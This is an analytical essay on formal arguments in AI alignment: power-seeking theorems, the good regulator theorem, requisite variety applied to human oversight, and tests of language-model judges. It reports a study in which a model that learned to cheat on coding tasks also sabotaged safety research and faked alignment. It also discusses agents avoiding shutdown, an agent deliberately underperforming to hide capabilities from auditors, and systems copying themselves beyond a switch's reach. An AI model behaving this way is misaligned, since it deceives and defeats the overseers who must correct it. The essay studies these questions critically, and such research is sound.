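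Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned in other tests. When they repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same both times, so counting the goals that fit them would give the same answer. The goals a model picks up evidently depend on how it interprets its own behaviour, which a list of possible goals does not include.

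### The power-seeking theorems

A counting argument can be rigorous if it states its measure. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask whether an agent that maximises reward would usually try to keep its options open. They use a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

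They define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do on average, if someone drew its reward function R at random:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward under the best policy. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and rescales the rest to an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, or 1/2. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, it picks the better one, and its power is 2/3. With n such states, its power is n/(n + 1).

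The main results don't require rewards to be drawn evenly. Suppose an agent can let itself be shut down or continue to any of three other final states, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of these, and the agent does better by staying on in the other 18. So whatever the four rewards are, avoiding shutdown is better in three quarters of the assignments. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions.

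The result follows from the symmetry between the states, and the measure is explicit. But developers don't shuffle rewards, and if they reward an agent for being off, its best policy is to be off. Turner and colleagues themselves note that a suitable distribution over rewards gives even the shutdown state the most power. The theorem describes what is typical across shuffled reward functions, so predicting what one particular system will do requires a reason to think its reward function is typical.

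*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters changes which outcomes it chooses. Any procedure that chooses outcomes by their expected utility qualifies, including one that settles for a good enough outcome. The count is now over parameter settings, and the result is again about most of them.

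Turner has since sharply criticized how people use these results. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that common training methods use reward to strengthen some of a network's tendencies, and that the trained network need not try to get reward. If so, the best policy for a reward function is a poor guide to what training on that reward produces. Turner later wrote that the 2019 paper makes this mistake strongly and the 2022 paper less so, and joked that writing two papers on irrelevant counting arguments made Turner an expert on them. Turner still likes the mathematics and considers the 2022 paper closer to realistic agents. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such theorems reveal about whether AI will soon pose an existential risk.

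The theorems still hold, and they would be directly relevant to a system that searches for the plan with the highest score, if nobody had checked how the score treats shutdown. Applying them to a trained language model requires evidence that training produces goals in roughly the proportions that the theorems count. That evidence is missing here, as it is in the argument about scheming.

### Effective accelerationism and the second law

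Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. It also appeals to the number of ways things can happen, but reaches an optimistic conclusion. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), was published under pseudonyms, one of them used by the physicist Guillaume Verdon. It argues that physics makes futures more likely when matter in them captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. It concludes that, because intelligent civilisations are good at this, people should follow the "will of the universe" and help them grow.

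The physics comes largely from Jeremy England's work on driven systems, which a steady supply of energy keeps away from equilibrium. His work starts from the exact result that a process that raises total entropy by ΔS is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as the same process running backwards. With ΔS = 10k, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely.

In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013), England applied this to things that copy themselves. If they make copies at a rate g, and the copies break down into raw material at a rate δ, each copying must produce entropy of at least

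ΔS ≥ k ln(g/δ)

Something that copies itself a million times faster than it breaks down must therefore produce at least 13.8k of entropy per copy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. England estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum heat. Researchers can test the bound because they can measure growth rates and heat separately.

But the bound gives the least entropy that something must produce when it copies itself. It doesn't imply that things that produce more entropy will become more common. An electric heater produces far more entropy than a bacterium but doesn't copy itself. The underlying result compares a process with its own reverse, whereas the manifesto's argument depends on comparing different futures.

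England came closer to such a comparison in *Dissipative Adaptation in Driven Self-Assembly* (2015). Which of two arrangements a driven system ends up in depends on how much work it absorbed on the way, the energy of each arrangement, and how easily the system can reach it. The system therefore doesn't always end up in the arrangement that involved absorbing more work. In 2021, Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues tested a related idea with small flapping robots inside a ring. The robots spent most of their time in orderly patterns in which the driving jostled them least.

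Even a general tendency towards dissipation wouldn't favour civilisation in particular. A wildfire also dissipates energy, releasing in hours what a forest took decades to store. An argument from driven matter to the growth of intelligence would need a measure over the possible histories of a planet and some evidence that real history follows it, and the manifesto has neither.

No result in physics could show that something is good because it tends to happen. Iron tends to rust, and people paint bridges to prevent it. Growth wouldn't need a movement to promote it if it were inevitable, and if people can speed it up or slow it down, they need some reason other than the tendency itself to choose one over the other. Accelerationists do have such reasons, for instance that economic growth has lifted billions of people out of poverty. That is a serious argument, and its strength doesn't depend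 on thermodynamics.

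## Read the theorem and not its title: the good regulator theorem

Unlike the main step of the accelerationists' argument from physics, the good regulator theorem from cybernetics has a proof, but people tend to cite its title instead of its result. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome within wanted bounds, such as a thermostat or an overseer. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a result about how the best regulators' actions depend on the system. If the title were literally true, any AI that could reliably steer the world would have to be, or contain, a model of it, and alignment researchers could hope to find that model and read it.

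### What Conant and Ashby proved

The set-up has a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z. The state varies at random, the regulator has full information about it, and S and R together determine Z. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when H(Z), the Shannon entropy of the outcome, is as low as possible. Here is a small case, a room in three kinds of weather:

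| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | Comfortable | Too hot | Too hot |
| Open window | Too cold | Comfortable | Too hot |
| Air conditioner | Too cold | Comfortable | Comfortable |

Suppose hot, mild and cold days are equally common. A regulator uses the air conditioner on hot days, opens the window on mild days, and tosses a coin between the heater and the window on cold days. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always uses the heater on cold days, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is 0.

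The proof generalises this example. Entropy falls whenever two probabilities become more unequal while their sum stays the same. For instance, moving one percentage point from "too cold" to "comfortable" lowers it from 0.650 to 0.626 bits. If a regulator randomises, in some state, between two actions with different outcomes, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall lowers the entropy. If the outcomes are equally common, a shift in either direction lowers it. So an optimal regulator can randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome.

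On mild days, the window and the air conditioner both keep the room comfortable, so a regulator can choose between them at random and still be optimal. Conant and Ashby exclude this needless randomness by considering only the simplest optimal regulator. The whole theorem is that this regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

### How the title goes further

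The word "every" in the title is too strong. Conant and Ashby point out that other regulators can do equally well without being models in their sense, and call these regulators "unnecessarily complex".

Calling the function h a "model" is a bigger stretch, because h is just a list of responses. A card on the wall that reads "cold: heater; mild: window; hot: air conditioner" satisfies the theorem, but nobody could use it to predict tomorrow's weather or what the heater would do on a hot day. The list can also ignore differences between states. Using the air conditioner on both mild and hot days is also optimal, and a regulator that does this need not distinguish them. Conant and Ashby discuss several definitions of a model and concede that by adjusting them one could "make practically any assertion one likes (such as that in our title)" true.

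In some systems the best regulator ignores the state. If the house has a cellar that is comfortable in any weather, a family that always sits there gets an entropy of zero. The family's policy is technically a function of the weather, but a constant one.

As with Fadli's ethical entropy, low entropy doesn't mean a good outcome. A thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F (177°C) keeps the entropy of its outcomes minimal. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, such as the shots that hit a flying pheasant, but switch to entropy, partly because it also works for outcomes we can classify but not measure on a scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl. By the new definition, street cleaners who stay at home and leave the street dirty every day regulate it better than cleaners who keep it clean nine days out of ten.

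### Papers that cite the title

Recent AI papers often cite the theorem's title as its result. In *The CASE Framework*, a scheme for governing AI agents in companies, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) write that Conant and Ashby showed that every good regulator "must contain a model of that system". They apply this to the limits of human oversight, where it would imply that overseers need a model of the agents they oversee. The theorem doesn't establish this, though it is sensible advice. An overseer who rejects every request makes the outcome perfectly predictable without knowing anything about the agents.

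"Contain" is also a change from the original title, in which the regulator must "be" a model. The new verb suggests a component that someone could locate. It is common in discussions of the theorem. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) use it in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a study of language models as judges. So does *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues that the theorem does not show that machines are conscious. That paper concedes more than it needs to when it grants that the theorem "establishes that the model must be present".

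Even a paper that states the theorem correctly can revert to the claim in the theorem's title. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the deterministic function from S to R in a table, then describes model-building as compulsory further down the same table. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) cites the theorem more carefully. It describes the modelling claim as Conant and Ashby's interpretation of their theorem and adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

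### Regulators with incomplete information

Several researchers have tried to prove something closer to the title. The original theorem assumes that the regulator has full information about the system, which is a weakness. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, relaxed this assumption by giving the regulator only an observation X, from which it can infer the odds of each state. Wentworth also replaced low entropy with high expected utility, which solves the problem of the 350°F thermostat. The best regulator without needless variation then chooses its action according to P(S|X), the probabilities of the states given the observation. If frost on the window and ice on the pond imply the same odds of a cold day, the regulator acts the same way in both cases.

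Wentworth was unsure whether this also holds for entropy, because minimising entropy separately for each observation may not minimise it overall. If the outcome is always A after one observation and always B after another, it has zero entropy given either observation, but 1 bit overall if the two observations are equally common. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* settles the question and also allows for random noise in the outcome. Suppose that after some observation the regulator takes one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and hold everything else fixed. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of two distributions, weighted by these probabilities. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and strictly higher if the parts differ and both have nonzero weight. Either q = 0 or q = 1 therefore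 achieves the minimum, so again the best regulator need not randomise.

As that post stresses, these results are about the regulator's behaviour, not its structure. The regulator acts as if it calculated the odds and then decided, but a long enough list pairing observations with responses would behave the same way. The results also allow a constant policy if one action is best after every observation.

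### When memory has to hold a model

Wentworth's stronger result, often called the "gooder regulator" theorem, does constrain the inside of a regulator. The regulator makes its observation X and stores a summary M. Later it receives a second input Y, which determines the decision it faces, and it has to act on M and Y alone. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The regulator acts optimally.
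- M contains no more information than optimal action requires.
- The possible decisions are varied enough that, for any two different sets of odds on S, some Y makes different actions best.

Under these conditions, the values of M correspond one to one with the distributions P(S|X). If two observations imply different distributions over S, they require different actions for some Y, so M must take different values for them. Observations that imply the same distribution never require different actions, so recording which one occurred would use unnecessary memory.

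Suppose someone reads a weather forecast in the evening and can keep only a short note of it. In the morning they can buy a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and they should buy it if the chance of rain in percent is higher than the price in dollars. If the price is always $50, they only need to write "above 50" or "below 50", so forecasts of 20 and 40 percent can get the same note. If the price might also be $30, those two forecasts can lead to different decisions, so they need different notes. If the price could be anything, the note has to record the exact probability.

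A trained neural network looks somewhat like this, with the training data as X, the weights as M and a new question as Y. But real networks aren't optimal, and they may store a lot that they don't need. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) doesn't assume that an agent is optimal or that it stores only what it needs. The agent bets on what will happen next, and its regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Suppose that an event has a 75 percent chance of happening after one history and a 25 percent chance after another. The agent should bet on the event after the first history and against it after the second. If its memory is in the same state after both, it bets the same way in both cases, or with the same probabilities if it randomises, so it is wrong half the time on average. Each wrong bet lowers its chance of success from 75 to 25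 percent, which is a regret of two thirds, so its average regret is one third. Any agent with a lower average regret must therefore have memory that distinguishes the two histories.

This result does constrain what an agent stores, and one can check its premise by measuring regret. But as Nayebi notes, it applies only to distinctions that the tests reward. It also doesn't specify the format of the memory, so an auditor who knows that some difference exists among billions of numbers still has to find it.

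### A model for the observer

An ordinary thermostat doesn't fit the 1970 set-up well, because it measures the outcome, the room's temperature, and acts repeatedly. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argues that such a device regulates a room without modelling anything. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) covers this case by changing what it means to have a model.

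In this version, an agent and its environment each have a state, and some combinations of the two states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside. For example, suppose the temperature in a room rises by one degree per step when the thermostat is on and falls by one when it is off. The thermostat switches off at 21 degrees and on again at 19. Starting from 19 degrees, the pair cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

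An observer can now describe the thermostat as believing, when it is on, that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. If the thermostat is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21. A reading of 21 rules out 20. The thermostat then switches off, and the belief assigned to that state allows for 21. Virgo and colleagues prove that such a description exists for every good regulator in their sense.

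Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every regulator, but the model can be trivial. A doorstop has one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere in the range where it stays open. A detective who eliminates suspects would have a much richer set of beliefs. They accept both cases and say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

This repair has also been overinterpreted. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (Zhuravlev, 2026) applies it to observers in a speculative theory of physics. The abstract says that observers that meet the conditions must maintain internal models, but the corresponding proposition says only that they can be interpreted as doing so.

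The internal model principle, a control theorem first proved for linear systems in the 1970s, involves a more literal model. A controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Cruise control is a simple example. If a car adds throttle only in proportion to its current shortfall in speed, it stays slightly slow on a long hill, because without a shortfall there would be no extra throttle. A controller that also keeps a running total of past shortfalls can bring the error to zero, and the total settles at the value that offsets the hill. The "model" here is that total, a single number that stays constant when the slope does.

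### World models recovered from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion stated in the title, which is the one that matters most for AI agents. They reject the 1970 theorem as evidence for it because a constant policy can satisfy the theorem. Their world model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

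The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and its probabilities don't change. The agent has full information about the current state and takes instructions, which can be sequences of up to n subgoals. For every such instruction, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can give the agent instructions and watch what it does can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

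√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The recovery method uses choices between two goals. Suppose a push opens a stiff door 30 percent of the time. An experimenter tells a robot to push the door ten times and achieve either "it opens at most k times" or "it opens more than k times", and to show by its first move which goal it has chosen. An optimal robot chooses the likelier goal. With k = 2 that is "more than 2", with a probability of 62 percent, and with k = 3 it is "at most 3", at 65 percent. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the door opens on roughly 26 to 35 percent of pushes, using only the robot's first moves and without anyone pushing the door.

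The estimates become more accurate as goals get longer, but slowly. For a transition with probability one half and an agent that never falls short (δ = 0), the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1 when n is 51, and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent optimal only for one-step goals need not reveal anything about the probabilities, so the need for a model comes from planning over several steps.

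They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This was fortunate, because the assumption is very demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on goals of every length. Suppose an agent has one weak spot where its chance of success is 99 percent of the best possible. On a goal that passes through that spot 100 times, its chance of success falls to about 37 percent of the best possible, and on one that passes through it 1,000 times, to about 0.004 percent. Lu and colleagues therefore certify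 a model one transition at a time, wherever the agent is competent. Their basic certificate compares the model's estimate of a transition's probability with the true probability, which an auditor must therefore already know.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and have incomplete information. Oddly, an agent in the proof can achieve the test goals optimally by wandering at random after its first move, because it has unlimited time. All its knowledge of the world is expressed in that first move, and it never uses that knowledge to navigate.

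### Which result supports inspecting an AI's model

Neither the 1970 theorem nor its extensions to incomplete information support any of the three things people in alignment hope are true: that a capable agent has a model inside it, that people can read the model, and that the agent uses it to decide what to do. Virgo and colleagues provide a description of the agent that an observer can adopt. Wentworth's and Nayebi's results are about the inside of an agent, but they show only that its memory must preserve certain information in some code.

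Richens and colleagues offer the most support, because people can actually extract their model. They suggest that this could help people check agents' plans in domains that humans understand poorly. But the model comes from the agent's behaviour, and as they state, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it for planning. The method also needs many test goals. According to Nayebi, the number grows as n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is on the order of 100,000 for Richens and colleagues' small environment with n = 50. A world described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and so about a billion billion pairs of states.

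Better evidence for readable inner models comes from experiments on particular networks. Researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the position on a game board from a network's internal activity. They then altered that activity and checked whether the network's moves changed as if the board had changed. This tests whether the network's activity contains the board position and whether the network uses it. Richens and colleagues caution, however, that the probe itself may supply part of the model.

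None of this reveals what an agent wants. Richens and colleagues infer a world model from an agent's actions and goals, so they must take the goals as given. If an agent deliberately did badly on the test goals, perhaps to hide its capabilities, the method would return wrong probabilities. An auditor who relies on the method has to assume that the agent is trying to do what it is told, which is much of what an alignment audit is meant to find out.

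## Work out when a limit applies: requisite variety and human oversight

An overseer has to respond to an AI system as well as understand it. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved the law of requisite variety, which limits what a regulator with few responses can achieve, fourteen years before he coauthored the good regulator theorem. People who write about alignment use the law to argue that humans can't control systems more complex than themselves. Whether they are right depends on a premise that many statements of the law leave out.

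### The law and its premise

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player picks a row as the disturbance. The regulator sees that choice and picks a column as the response, and the entry where the two meet is the outcome. Ashby calls the number of different possibilities "variety", so a table with 12 rows has a disturbance variety of 12.

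The premise is that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so no column contains the same entry twice. For example, suppose a faulty station clock jumps forward each night by a whole number of hours from 1 to 12, and each morning the caretaker can turn it back by 0, 1 or 2 hours. If the caretaker made the same correction every morning, the 12 possible jumps would leave the clock in 12 different positions.

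The caretaker can leave the fewest possible positions by grouping the jumps in threes. Turning the clock back 0 hours after a jump of 1, 1 hour after a jump of 2 and 2 hours after a jump of 3 always leaves it one hour fast. The same three responses leave it four hours fast after jumps of 4 to 6, seven after jumps of 7 to 9, and ten after jumps of 10 to 12. That leaves four positions, and no strategy can leave fewer. Each response leads to a given position after only one of the jumps, so with three responses at most three jumps can end in the same position, and 12 jumps need at least four positions.

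With logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Here the varieties are log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. Later writers usually phrase Ashby's summary as "only variety can destroy variety".

The law limits how many outcomes remain, not how good they are. Under the strategy above, the clock is always wrong. A caretaker who wants the right time as often as possible should instead correct jumps of 12, 1 and 2 hours, which makes the clock right after 3 of the 12 jumps. Having many responses also doesn't guarantee success. In one of Ashby's tables, with five disturbances and four responses, the regulator can always get outcome a, can get outcome b only after some disturbances, and can never get outcome c, because c isn't in the table.

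### When one response is enough

If the caretaker also has a button that sets the clock to the right time by radio, that single response gives the right outcome after all 12 jumps. The column for this button contains the same entry 12 times, so the premise fails and the law no longer requires four outcomes.

A shutdown switch could work the same way for an AI system. If switching the system off is safe whatever it was about to do, an overseer with one switch can prevent every harm, even if the system has a billion ways of causing it. Whether switching it off is safe depends on the system. It would not be safe if the system had copied itself elsewhere, or if people depended on it to run a hospital.

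There are also cases between these extremes. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by log k:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

If the caretaker only cares which third of the dial the hour hand is in, four different jumps can count as the same outcome. Then k is 4, and three suitable corrections are enough for all 12 jumps.

In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call this reduction buffering. They warn that a popular version of the law, in which the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. They also advise designers to always maximise a system's internal variety,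 because it could meet an unlimited variety of disturbances. This advice doesn't follow, because no finite variety could match an unlimited one, and their own bacterium manages with two actions.

### The limit in terms of information

A caretaker with 12 possible corrections who can't see the clock is no better off than one with a single correction. So Ashby also stated the law in terms of communication: a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby recalls that he found the law first and only later noticed that it was related to Theorem 10 in Shannon's theory of communication.

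That theorem is about repairing a noisy message. Suppose someone sends 1,000 random bits and noise flips each one with a probability of 10 percent. An observer who sees both the original and the received message tells the receiver which bits to correct. In long messages this takes about 0.47 bits per bit sent, the entropy of a coin weighted 90/10, so the observer needs a channel that can carry about 470 bits. If the channel carries less, some errors must remain. In Ashby's translation, the noise is the disturbance, the correction channel is the regulator, and the "message" to preserve is a constant, such as the right temperature.

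In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a closely related bound that separates what a controller achieves by looking from what it could achieve without looking:

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_fixed + I(X; C)

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ is the state afterwards, and C is the action. The left side is the entropy the controller removes. ΔH_fixed is the most entropy that any one fixed action could remove, over all starting distributions, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the action. Feedback can therefore raise the limit on entropy removed by at most one bit for each bit of information the controller has gathered about the state.

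A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has 1 bit of entropy. A controller wants it off and can either flip it or leave it alone. Neither action removes any entropy by itself, so ΔH_fixed is zero. If the controller can't see the switch, the entropy stays at 1 bit. If it reads the switch correctly 90 percent of the time, it gains 0.53 bits of information. The switch then ends up off 90 percent of the time, leaving 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has removed as much entropy as it gained in information. With a perfect reading, it removes the whole bit. A third action that turns the switch off whatever its position would remove the whole bit without any reading, so adding it would raise ΔH_fixed to 1.

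The bound has the same parts as Ashby's law, with ΔH_fixed in the role of log k. In fact, Ashby's 1956 proof for entropies already contains the mutual information, though not under that name. Writing D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome, and keeping the premise, Ashby derives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

where H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known. The last two terms together are minus the mutual information between D and R. If the regulator never randomises, H(R|D) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the responses, which gives the more familiar form of the law.

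### The argument about human oversight

The alignment argument starts from the fact that people can read, think and decide only so fast. As AI systems become more numerous and complex, more situations will need human correction, until there are more than people can handle. This will happen even if every system reports honestly and flags each decision it is unsure about. People will then have to improve their own minds or give up control. In another version, the AI systems are themselves the disturbances, and a society full of advanced AI can protect its values from their influence only as fast as its members can send corrections.

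An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* has the same structure. A general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's information comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the 10 million bits needed for a complete account.

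*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and makes requisite variety one of four conditions for it. The other conditions are the ability to change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned. The paper distinguishes what a system could do, its "intrinsic variety", from what it will do, its "effective variety", and holds that the effective variety must meet the variety of the environment. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar requirement for AI agents as a theorem: complete control requires V(R) ≥ V(E), where V(E) is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states of the environment.

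Neither paper states Ashby's premise, and the requirement is false without it. A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, yet it regulates a room whose air can be in an astronomical number of states. Chin and colleagues come closer to a correct condition in their summary, which requires an appropriate action for every plausible state of the environment. They also use "variety" for things that aren't variety in Ashby's sense. They describe a heating system too weak for a blizzard as lacking variety, but a heater with a hundred settings has plenty of variety and can still be too weak to warm the room.

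### How many different responses oversight needs

When a large system is hard to regulate, Ashby argued, the usual cause is the variety of the disturbances that the regulator has to counter, rather than size itself. This variety tends to grow with size but need not. Another of the book's exercises concerns a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which is about 6.3 bits per second. The sea has far more variety than this, but experience shows that the controls are normally sufficient, because most differences between waves don't require a different order from the bridge. Ashby asks the reader to infer an upper limit on the disturbances that threaten the ship.

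For human oversight, the relevant number is the size of the smallest set of responses that includes an acceptable one for every situation. Suppose an AI agent can take a million different actions and must submit each for approval. The number of possible actions doesn't affect how many responses the reviewer needs. If the reviewer only wants to prevent harm, refusing everything is enough. If the reviewer also wants the useful actions to go ahead, two responses are enough, approve and refuse.

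The reviewer does need information to choose between the two responses, but not much in Shannon's sense. If 1 action in 100 is harmful, identifying the harmful ones takes only 0.08 bits per action on average. But it might take a week of reading code to find out whether a particular action is harmful. The bounds depend on how much information the regulator has, not on how much work it took to get it. A lot of the worry about human oversight is about that work, as AI systems produce plans and programs that people struggle to understand. That worry is serious, but it doesn't follow from requisite variety.

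The law does matter when different problems need different corrections and no single response is safe. Suppose AI agents run a power grid that nobody can just switch off, and 10,000 faults an hour each need one of eight equally likely repairs. Choosing the repairs takes 3 bits per fault, or 30,000 bits an hour. If a hundred operators each choose one repair every five minutes, together they make 1,200 choices an hour, or 3,600 bits. They can handle 12 percent of the faults, however they divide the work. To do better, they would need fewer faults, a repair that works for several kinds of fault, or help choosing repairs.

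Ashby pointed out that when one regulator builds another, the first one's capacity doesn't limit the second's. So the law of requisite variety doesn't prevent people from building automated overseers that can respond to much more than people can, but it also doesn't guarantee that such an overseer would serve its builders. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which giving a subsystem more variety lets it cope with more disturbances but also gives it more ways to pursue other goals. This is why a delivery company doesn't give its drivers unlimited discretion.

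People may also not need to keep correcting a system forever. Someone who can only answer yes or no can still give more than a thousand different sequences of ten answers. Ashby imagines searching for one particular atom among the 10⁷³ in the visible universe. If each question halves the number of candidates, a search at one question per second takes just over four minutes. If a finite description could capture what people want, and a system reliably followed it, people could supply the description slowly and then stop. Nobody knows how long that description would be, and making the system follow it is the original alignment problem.

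### Whether the law is a tautology

In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law, and argues that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of contrary cases and may lead controller designers to miss options. On this view, matching variety with variety is one strategy among others, useful in some situations.

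Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote in his 1956 book that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. Experiments can only fill in the table. Every theorem is a tautology in this sense, which is no objection by itself, because people often don't see what follows from their premises. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law a very simple theorem of information theory with "truly profound consequences".

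Ashby's own defence was that the law is trite in simple cases but useful in complicated ones. A press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in exposure and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. It is less obvious that reorganising an overloaded ministry can't raise its performance above a certain maximum. Ashby compared this limit to the one Shannon found for communication channels, where engineers had assumed that with a little more skill they could always get more information through.

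However, Ashby's example of such guidance is not very convincing. He concluded from the law that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly thought to be total, amounted to only one man-power. That conclusion needs a table of disturbances and outcomes for Germany, which Ashby didn't provide. He also overlooked the regulators that a dictator can build out of other people.

Dewhurst's point about missed options is stronger than the charge of tautology. Someone who believes that only variety can control variety will try to give overseers more responses, and may not look for a reset, a barrier or a simpler system to oversee. A designer can tell when to look for these by checking the premise, but someone who knows only the slogan won't do that.

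### Stafford Beer and Cybersyn

The British management consultant Stafford Beer applied the law to companies. A company can get into many more situations than its managers can deal with, so Beer advised managers to reduce the variety that reached them, for instance by asking for reports only on exceptions, and to multiply their own responses by delegating decisions. He called the first attenuation and the second amplification.

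In 1971 the government of Salvador Allende, which was rapidly nationalising Chilean industry, invited Beer to help manage it. The project, Cybersyn, used telex machines to send production figures from factories to Santiago, where a computer compared them with expected values and flagged only the unusual ones. Warnings were meant to go first to the factory concerned, and to a higher level only if the factory didn't solve the problem within an agreed time. If 100 factories each sent 10 figures a day and 1% were unusual, managers would have 10 figures a day to consider instead of 1,000.

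In October 1972, when truck owners went on strike, the government used the telex network to find out where goods were short and to direct the trucks still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before the whole system was in regular use, so Cybersyn provides little evidence about the law. The telex network was useful during the strike, but quick communication would help in a strike under almost any theory of management.

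The filter works if most differences between the figures don't call for different decisions, which is when Ashby's premise fails. It can also hide a problem that the figures don't show. In a self-published chapter, *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (2019), Berrisford calls applications of the law to institutions and nations arguably "more art than science". That seems fair to Beer, whose advice was often sensible but rarely included a measurement of variety on either side of the inequality.

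### A test on language models as judges

In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho published experiments based on Ashby's requirements for a regulator, which include a stated goal, information about disturbances, enough variety and a channel with enough capacity. Their regulator is a language model that judges another model's output, in a system that acts on the judge's reports.

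The experiments used seven public datasets and varied only what the judge could see. A "blind" judge saw the output, sometimes with the question, while an "informed" judge also saw the material that the output had to be consistent with. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a model answered that the passages it had retrieved did not make this clear. The blind judge found nothing wrong in three attempts, because it could not tell a cautious answer from a false one without the passages. When the judge was shown the passages, one of which gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot, it noticed the error.

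Using a better judge didn't make up for the missing source document. On 1,100 factual claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The Touchette–Lloyd bound suggests why, since a regulator can't use information it never received. But Kumar and colleagues caution that testing three judges can't establish a limit for all judges.

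They then had models revise their answers using the judge's reports, and a program or an answer key scored the revisions. These are the results after one round:

| Feedback | Instructions: constraints met | Questions: answers correct | Arithmetic: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
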